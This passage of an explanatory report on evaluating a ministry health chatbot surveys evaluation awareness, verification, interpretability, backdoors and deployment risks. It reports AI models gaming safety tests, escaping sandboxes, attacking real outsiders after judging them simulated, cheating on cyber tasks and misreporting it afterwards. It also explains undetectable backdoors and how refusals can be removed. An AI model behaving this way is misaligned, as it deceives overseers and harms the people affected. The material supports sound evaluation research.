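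The effect on behaviour is the hardest to measure. It requires comparing how the same model behaves on the same task when it suspects a test and when it doesn't, and there is no simple way to remove the suspicion.

### From telling tests apart to acting on it

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given a random example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. This showed that models could tell the difference when asked, but not that they did so unprompted or acted on it.

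The same year, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* found that models were less likely to break rules covertly when their reasoning included the idea that they were being tested. Taylor and colleagues cite that study and the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as examples of evaluation gaming that threatens alignment audits, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

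Test recognition then appeared in models from more developers. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), a lab called Neo Research reported it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in June 2026. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

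The highest figure comes from AISI's December 2026 findings, in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs of a pre-release test. But considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and a cautious model might consider it in ordinary use too. The 96% would be much less worrying if the model also considered the possibility in 90% of real conversations than if it did so in 5%.

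Anthropic's own measure relates more directly to behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of the test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card gives almost no detail on how the choices changed, or by how much. Without that detail, an assessor can't use the 43% figure to correct a failure rate.

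### Reading the fall from 39% to 3.1%

Anthropic reported fewer sandbox escapes when it released Mythos 5.2, as Kovacs (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what a model can reach. In a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

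How much of that fall would carry over to real use depends on how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects one in a share a of scenarios, then

measured rate = a × rate when suspicious + (1 − a) × rate when not suspicious.

Suppose a were 96%, as in AISI's test. A measured rate of 3.1% would then fit any of these cases:

| Rate when suspicious | Rate when not suspicious |
|---|---|
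| 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1.6% | 39% |
| 0% | 78% |

In the first row, suspicion makes no difference and the improvement is real. In the middle row, an unsuspecting Mythos 5.2 behaves as badly as Mythos 5 did in its test. The 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests, so the table isn't an estimate of what Mythos 5.2 would do. But the low rate alone can't show whether the improvement is real.

Some evidence suggests a real improvement. Anthropic also found significant evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, which still broke the rules in 39% of scenarios, so awareness doesn't automatically produce good behaviour. Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 despite scoring lower on Anthropic's measure of awareness. Inability to escape is an unlikely explanation. When AISI separately told a pre-release version to try to get out of a simulated sandbox, the model refused in 64% of runs, but 45% of its attempts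 in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm.

The best evidence on the other side is a small experiment by another blogger, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). On a task designed to elicit cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

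peralice also gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, and it cheated. It seemed to mislead users and exploit weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5, even though it cheated about a third as often on the tasks built as traps. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, a model that has learned to avoid obvious traps would produce this pattern.

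AISI and Anthropic disagree about why models newer than Mythos 5 behave better, with one crediting training and the other pointing to awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement is probably too large for test awareness to explain fully, given how badly Mythos 5 behaved despite that awareness. But nobody can say how much of the improvement would remain outside a test, and Anthropic itself says that models' frequent suspicion of being tested makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

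The same uncertainty could invalidate the calculation for Certificate A. Suppose the ministry's chatbot gave 3 million clean answers but identified a possible test in 96% of cases. If this could change its behaviour, only the other 120,000 answers would be evidence of how it responds to the public. The upper bound would rise from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 40,000.

### When recognition changes little, or makes things worse

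Some researchers think the worry about recognition is too broad. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use, on long tasks in which an AI agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better for tests.

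Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation measured changed the success rate substantially, and naming the wrong objective had the opposite effect. The models that did much worse in tests than in real use also misidentified the objective most often. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence, for example, might continue despite a warning.

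This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line described what the benchmark measured. A test can therefore make a system look either more dangerous or safer than it is. But the comparison covered agents doing long tasks, so it is weak evidence about a chatbot answering health questions.

Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model more dangerous. In July 2026, in the AISI cyber test that affected real people, Mythos 5 had real internet access and had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. It took unauthorised actions against outsiders in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

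Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other developers' models. They recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

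How much this matters for the ministry depends on the kind of test. A question about ibuprofen copied from a real conversation contains few clues that an assessor sent it. In the limited trial, the chatbot's answers go to real users, so a random sample of those answers shows how it treats the public, provided it can't tell the trial from the full service. Recognition is a bigger problem for invented emergencies and red-team requests.

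### Cheating on capability tests

A score can also misstate a model's abilities if the model cheats. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task or against its rules. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, and a model can cheat whether or not it has recognised a test.

AISI looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tasks, in which a model must hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. Each task limits what the model may attack, and nobody told the models to cheat. Another language model read the full record of each attempt and flagged violations. AISI checked that model against known examples and treats its counts as minimums, since it may have missed some violations.

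Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested had tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched for published solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task. More capable models didn't cheat more often, which suggests to AISI that the details of training matter a good deal. When a setup mistake made one task impossible, a model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

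Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check. They didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

AISI has people read the transcripts behind its published results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in them. It can't rule out cheating that nobody noticed. Cheating significantly affected an evaluation that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

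A model can also recognise a test and cheat on it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-research benchmark and decrypted the answers. The score then reflects how well the model can obtain the answer key rather than how well it can do web research. If the ministry's chatbot can search the web, the assessor should keep the Certificate B test offline and check what the chatbot looked up.

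Scores can also be too low. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites results in which models showed less ability on tests that appeared to be about safety than on those that appeared to be about capability. An assessor who relied on the lower score could wrongly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

### Making tests harder to recognise

The usual remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI's advice includes giving models consistent data and realistic replies from the tools they use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). This removes clues, but extreme situations are hard to disguise, and they were among the main cases where Mythos Preview clearly recognised a test. Realism can also be dangerous, because the internet access that made AISI's cyber test more like real work also let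 Mythos 5 reach real people.

Brazilek and Ornament instead suggest making real use look more like a test, so that a model can never be sure nobody is checking. The Mythos 5 incident is a strong argument against this, because a model that wrongly concludes that real people are simulated may treat them worse.

An assessor can also replay real traffic by giving a new release questions that users asked an old one, so the wording isn't artificial. This works best for single questions, because later messages in a conversation respond to what the old release said. To test an agent this way, the assessor would also have to recreate the websites and files the old release used, which could reintroduce clues that it is a test. A replay also can't include a dangerous request that nobody has made yet.

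Comparing test results with behaviour in use measures the problem directly. OpenAI has started tracking this gap, so it could notice if its tests become less representative. The ministry could do the same after launch. If clinicians found 12 material false statements in 1,000 test answers and 26 in 1,000 live answers to similar questions, the gap would be 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.6, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. If a harm occurred in only one answer in a million, both samples would almost certainly contain no cases of it.

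The remaining approach is to look inside the model. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains how Anthropic searches the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test without saying so, then suppresses those signs and checks whether its behaviour changes. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, suppressing them made deceptive behaviour more common, by more than in other recent models. This is direct evidence that recognition had been improving the test results.

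The size of the change is harder to interpret, because the intervention may leave some recognition in place and may also disturb other things. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may behave consistently whether or not it recognises a test, or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong thing. Taylor and colleagues consider the more advanced methods of this kind too immature for most safety-critical decisions. The methods are useful to an assessor mainly as a reason to distrust a good result.

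## Proving or inspecting instead of testing

Sampling leaves most inputs untested, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. A mathematical proof would avoid both problems because it can cover untested inputs and be checked without querying the model. Inspecting a model's internal workings might also reveal a dangerous mechanism before any input triggers it. Both methods already work on some systems, but they are much harder to apply to the ministry's chatbot.

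### A proof that covers every input

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a precise requirement for every input in a stated range. Suppose the ministry also runs a dose calculator for a children's medicine, and the calculator is a tiny neural network. It takes a child's weight x in kilograms and returns a single dose in milligrams:

dose = 12x − 5 × max(0, x − 30).

The last part works like a switch, because it has no effect until the weight passes 30 kg. Many larger networks consist mostly of switches like this one. The specification, which is the requirement in mathematical form, is that for every weight from 10 to 40 kg the dose is at most 15 mg per kilogram and at most 450 mg in total. The proof has two cases:

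- From 10 to 30 kg the switch is off, so the dose is 12x. That is less than 15x and never more than 360 mg.
- From 30 to 40 kg the switch is on, so the dose is 7x + 150. That is never more than 430 mg, and it is less than 15x for any weight above 18.75 kg.

This covers a child of 23.417 kg and every other weight in the range, which no number of test doses could do.

But the proof concerns only the number that goes into the formula. It still holds if a parent enters the weight of a 15 kg child in pounds, as 33. The calculator then returns 381 mg, or about 25 mg per kilogram, which is far over the limit.

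Each extra switch can double the number of cases. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 switches, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number. The software therefore had to rule out large groups of cases at once. One property concerned the score a network gives to "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

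Verification tools have since become much faster. Their annual competition has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), but the task was to check whether small changes to pixels could alter its label. Some open language models have a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many. Even if the tools could handle a model that large, the assessor would still need a specification of harm as exact as "at most 15 mg per kilogram".

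### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending such guarantees to powerful AI systems using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For the dose calculator, the world model would have had to include parents who enter weights in pounds.

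They rank versions of each part by how much safety it would provide. Specifications range from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which captures everything people might want in every context. Level 1 relies on the intuition of a pool of human judges, and the three clinicians in Certificate A's definition of harm are not far above that. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, with a standard set of tests at level 2 and a form of automated red teaming at level 4. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can at least calculate how much it hasn't yet covered.

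Dalrymple and colleagues use the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice as an example of a requirement that is hard to formalise. Since the harm depends on who follows the advice, the specification would need a very detailed world model. A weaker rule might forbid only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network.

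A measurable substitute can also fail. If the supplier trained the chatbot to mention an ambulance whenever someone reports chest pain, the chatbot could learn to add the mention to the end of an otherwise dangerous answer.

Some of the proposed uses are much narrower, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or software that translates a program into another language and proves that the two versions do the same thing. The paper also proposes a medical diagnosis agent, whose world model would have to describe human physiology, disease and the environmental factors that affect them.

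Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Second, an AI system capable of carrying out complicated dangerous plans would need to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit so that others can challenge them.

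The third reply is the strongest. The second doesn't help the ministry much, because a chatbot can hurt someone with one wrong sentence, without any plan. The first shows how accurate the world model would have to be. For this formula to support Certificate A, the world model could be wrong about the effects of at most 1 answer in 1 million. Without some other source of confidence, showing that would take about 3 million checked predictions, so the sampling problem would have moved from the chatbot to the world model.

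That could still be an improvement. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers could reuse specifications and verification methods for later systems, whereas testing has to start again with each release. Nobody has a good enough model of medicine for this, but if one existed, the ministry would pay for it once instead of paying for 3 million judged answers every time its supplier changed something.

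Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, put £59 million into a programme along these lines called Safeguarded AI. The clearest progress since 2024 has been in automated proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that AI might learn to do expert proof work "in the coming years", and by autumn 2026 it was completing some of the largest formal proofs ever attempted. Faster proving improves the verifier but doesn't determine what should be proved about health advice.

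### Checking the answer instead of the model

A proof assistant such as Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in the language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the ones before. Anthropic used AI to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which it published in September 2026. A month later the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version, also produced by AI, of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long.

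Users of these proofs don't need to know how reliable the AI that wrote them is, because a checker tests each proof. If a model writes 999 faulty proofs for every correct one, the checker rejects the faulty ones and only time is lost. The check works equally well when the model is trying to deceive its users. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can consist of a few hundred lines of human-written code, short enough for experts to examine closely.

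People still have to check that the theorem means what they intended. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), about AI-discovered attacks on cryptography, warns that this often takes human experts. For example, someone might formalise a claim about doses for "every child who weighs less than 10 kg and more than 40 kg". No such child exists, so the claim is true whatever the dose, and the checker will accept a proof of it.

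Some outputs are easy to check without a formal proof. The same post gives the example of an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Anyone can run the attack code against a weakened version of HAWK and see within hours whether it recovers the secret keys.

Health advice has no equivalent check. People learned from experiments and patients that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys of someone taking ramipril, and this can't be proved from a set of axioms. A programmer could write the contents of the ministry's leaflets in a formal language and prove that an answer agrees with them, but the leaflets may be wrong or may not suit the person asking. A proof also covers only the output it comes with, so a model's correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is no evidence that its next answer about paracetamol will be right.

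The ministry could still use proof for parts of its system. If the chatbot had to take every dose from a small piece of ordinary software and couldn't write one itself, engineers could prove that no displayed dose exceeded the maximum in the leaflets. That would have prevented the 6-gram paracetamol answer, but the chatbot could still recommend the wrong drug.

### Looking inside the model

Crash tests can support predictions about other crashes because engineers understand the physics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at a lower speed. Nobody has a comparable theory of which features of a question determine a language model's answer. Stanovsky and colleagues gave 11 open models 160 dangerous requests, each in 20 versions that differed only in details such as capital letters and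 layout. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between versions, and for one it varied by up to 20. An automated judge scored the answers and the models were fairly small, but the result illustrates how hard it is to predict a model's answers without such a theory.

Interpretability researchers try to provide that understanding. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests is a pattern of increases and decreases across the list, called a direction. Researchers can remove or add that pattern while the model runs and observe how it responds.

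Arditi, Obeso and colleagues did this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), using 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing one direction made the models mostly stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the direction changed the behaviour. The experiment also showed that anyone who can edit such a model can easily switch off its refusals.

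A model with an intact refusal direction may still be unsafe. It might not recognise a request as harmful, or it might give bad advice in reply to an innocent question, where refusal isn't involved. Ulurmak and Kurban treat findings such as the refusal direction as specific to the models and interventions tested, and want candidate indicators validated before anyone uses them as safety measures.

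Inspection could find failures too rare for sampling to catch. If one wording in 10 million makes the chatbot explain how to poison a relative, the mechanism responsible is always present in the model, so an inspector who could recognise it wouldn't have to guess the wording.

How much a clean inspection is worth depends on the detection rate, the share of dangerous mechanisms that the method would find. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the model contains one, and the inspection never raises a false alarm. After it finds nothing, the remaining chance is:

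| Detection rate | Chance that a dangerous mechanism is still there |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

With a low detection rate, the inspection has hardly changed anything. If nobody knows the rate, the assessor can't tell which row applies.

Researchers can estimate how often inspectors find faults by planting some and seeing whether they are found. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one planted objective in one model. Even if inspectors found 20 out of 20 planted faults, the detection rate could be as low as 86% at 95% confidence.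 Faults that arise by accident may also be harder to find than planted ones.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some models can contain backdoors that no practical inspection can detect, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company could plant a backdoor, then charge applicants to learn which small change to their details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, guarantees approval.

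Their first method works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can verify the signature. The company adds a signature checker to the model, and when part of an application is a valid signature of the rest, the checker overrides the model's decision. Even with the full code, someone without the key can't find an input for which the altered model's output differs from the original's. They might notice the checker, though, because this method doesn't try to hide it.

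The second method hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and training data, but it applies only to certain simple networks with one hidden layer. Training these networks starts from random numbers. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with those numbers, which still look random to anyone without the key.

This also limits formal verification. Suppose a training method produces classifiers that are never fooled by a small change to the input. A company that can plant an undetectable backdoor during that training can then produce a classifier that looks just as good but that a small change can fool on any input. A reliable verifier must never certify the backdoored classifier, but a fast verifier can't tell the two kinds apart, so it can hardly ever certify the robust ones either. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant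 obstacle to certifying that a classifier withstands such changes.

The hidden version of the result shows that a general method of inspecting finished models can't be both fast and complete, unless the cryptography fails. It doesn't directly cover language models, which have many layers and are trained for a long time after their random start. It also doesn't suggest that the ministry's supplier has planted anything.

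Some backdoors are easier to defend against. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studied attackers who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data. If the model can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples can learn it too, by repeating the training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a simple secret rule became easier for the defender to recover as the attack became more successful. When the rule was designed to be cryptographically hard to learn, neither the attack nor the defence did better than chance.

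The defender needs examples of the trigger, though, and those usually come from red teaming or from an attack that has already happened. Kaneko's result covers reconstructing a trigger rule but doesn't cover detecting that a backdoor exists. It also excludes attackers who tamper with the random numbers or write directly into the weights.

### Whether the cryptography still holds

AI systems found several new attacks on cryptography in 2026, so these backdoors may no longer be as well hidden as they were in 2022. A successful attack could help the assessor by making a backdoor detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on three assumptions.

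The signature method needs only a one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, because any such function is enough to build a signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the schemes. These results don't remove the threat, because a malicious supplier could choose a scheme that hasn't been broken.

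One version of the hidden backdoor relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It assumes that finding approximately the shortest step between grid points is impractical for arbitrary lattices. In November Anthropic disclosed a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, which designers use to make encryption more efficient. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found no better attack on mainstream systems using unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer. Other results from the same work strengthened the theory behind those systems. Aaronson (2026) likewise wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the general lattice problems apparently remain unbroken.

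The backdoor proof uses arbitrary lattices, so the new attack probably doesn't affect it. This is an inference, because neither CIRG nor Aaronson discusses backdoors. Even where the attack applies, an inspector would need a large quantum computer to run it, and CIRG estimates that using it against current encryption standards would take far more resources than is practical.

The other version relies on the planted clique problem. If a coin toss decides whether each pair among 10,000 people know each other, the largest group in which everyone knows everyone will have about 20 members. If someone then secretly picks 50 people and introduces them all to each other, they form an unusually large group. But no known method efficiently finds such groups as the population grows if their size stays well below the square root of the population (100 here). *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting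 and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026), from September, confirms that this is still the case after decades of effort. In November, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) proposed a new encryption method based partly on the same assumption. None of the year's published attacks appears to have broken it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss defences that don't require finding the backdoor. A user can add random noise to each input and average the model's answers, so that a small trigger no longer works. But the user has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and a supplier who knows about the defence can design a larger one. The supplier could also prove cryptographically that it had run the agreed training algorithm with random numbers chosen by the customer. This proof would take considerably more computing than the training itself. It also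 suits a customer who designs the training and rents the computers, whereas the ministry is buying a finished model from a company that designed and ran the training.

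## From a tested model to a product in use

The model the ministry buys will come with its supplier's test results. Engineers will then add the ministry's instructions, leaflet database and filter, any of which can change f(q), the chance of a bad answer.

### Instructions and further training

The ministry might instruct the chatbot to sound kind and reassuring. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, gave two older models an instruction like this. Llama 3.1 8B's score on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 22%, but its score on school maths rose from 39% to 65%, possibly because the detailed instruction also helped it reason in steps. GPT-4o-mini's score on factual questions fell from 73% to 62%. Nobody could have predicted these changes from the scores the models got without the instruction.

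A supplier can also give a model a particular tone by fine-tuning it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models on 1,617 conversations with the answers rewritten in a warmer style. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* is the paper on this experiment, which Bengio and colleagues cite. Errors rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, less than the 10 to 30 in the paper's abstract, and by 8.6 on medical exam questions. People with a worrying symptom are often upset, which exam questions don't reflect. When the user's message expressed sadness, the warm models made 11.9 points more errors than the originals.

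Shi and colleagues dispute that warmth is the cause. They fine-tuned three models on 15,870 conversations, once with the original wording and once with warm wording. A DeepSeek model's score on medical exam questions fell from 68% to 58% with the original wording and to 59% with the warm wording, so the tone made almost no difference. However, when Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned two models on cold answers, the models did about as well as before or better. An almost tenfold difference in the amount of training data between the studies may explain some of the disagreement. The cause matters less to the ministry than the fact that, in both studies, fine-tuning on ordinary conversations could make a model worse at medicine.

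### Search and filters

Letting a model look things up usually makes its answers more accurate, but it can also weaken its refusals. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, gave eight open models harmful requests, with and without a relevant web page to read. A judge model scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Pages that warned against the harmful behaviour raised the score by an average of 25% compared with no page. The harmful content came from the models' training, not from the page.

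Even when software filters screened both the requests and the answers, the answers were still more harmful with a page than without one. Having the model fetch the page in one step and receive the harmful request in the next helped somewhat, lowering the average score from 2.66 to 2.44.

*SafeSearch* (2025) found a similar effect when models could choose their own searches. The safest model in its comparison gave harmful answers to 1.9% of a set of harmful requests without search and 11.2% with it.

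These were fairly small models, and the ministry's leaflets are not web pages. But if somebody asks how much paracetamol would kill a person, the database will probably return the leaflet that warns about overdoses. The assessor should therefore send the poisoning requests to the complete chatbot, with the database connected.

### Updates that nobody announces

Many organisations use a model over the internet, under a name that the supplier can reassign to a newer version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

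Such changes seem to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 model services from 10 providers over more than four months. Each check recorded the probabilities the model gave for a single token, because a sudden, large shift in them suggests the model has changed. The study concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive, though it had no list of real changes to check its detections against. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that the model named in an organisation's compliance documents may no longer be the one its users get.

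### Longer conversations

Most benchmarks score a single answer to a single question, but people argue with chatbots. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers. When the teenager pushed back on an answer, the chatbots became 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to overstep on diagnosis, medication or substance misuse. This happened with more than 80% of the chatbots when their instructions didn't mention teenagers.

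*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) likewise found that risks to mental health typically built up over several messages across nine chatbots. Both studies used software to simulate users, so the exact rates may not apply to real people. Still, an assessor who tests only first answers would miss this kind of failure.

### Teams of agents

Some products divide the work among several AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals,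 because catching 27 of the 28 cases in the test data would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. The share of sepsis cases that the teams' programs caught fell by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop of the five models, at 3 points. A model's results when working alone, or even in a team on another task, would therefore have been a poor guide to how safely a team using it would perform.

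Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first described in human bystanders. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data or to fix a problem they found outside their own part. Single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams across the five models. The difference fell to 4 points after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The same explanation worked less well for the news task.

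Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. All the models came from Anthropic, and the impossible goals make the effect easier to see than it might be in ordinary work. But if one agent in the ministry's chatbot judged urgency and another wrote the advice, testing each separately could miss the same problem.

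### When the user is part of the system

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of people using language models for medical decisions. The 1,298 participants in Britain received scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and had to name a likely condition and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a GP. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would.

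Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) gives the main results:

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose a correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group, most of whom used search engines, identified the condition over 40% of the time, more often than the people with chatbots, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

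The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often left out details or got them wrong. The models also gave some misleading answers, and people struggled to pick out the good advice. Two participants described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and received correct advice to get help at once. The other wrote of a "terrible headache" and received a reply suggesting a migraine and rest in a dark room.

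The models date from 2024, and the participants were acting out a scenario rather than describing their own pain. Newer models may generate better questions. But the older models could already name the condition 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge alone would have helped little.

In a test cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched that year, underrated more than half of the emergencies and advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests can account for part of the failure rate.

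The advice to rest in a dark room would count as a failure under Certificate A if the assessor's test included someone who described the headache that vaguely. A correct answer that the user misunderstood or ignored would not count as a failure under either certificate. To find out whether the chatbot helps people, the ministry would need to run a trial like this one with its own chatbot and its own public.

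### Whether a model can be safe at all

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most questions about safety can't be answered without knowing where and how people will use the model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures someone to a harmful web page. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. On this view, certifying a model as safe without specifying its use is a category mistake.

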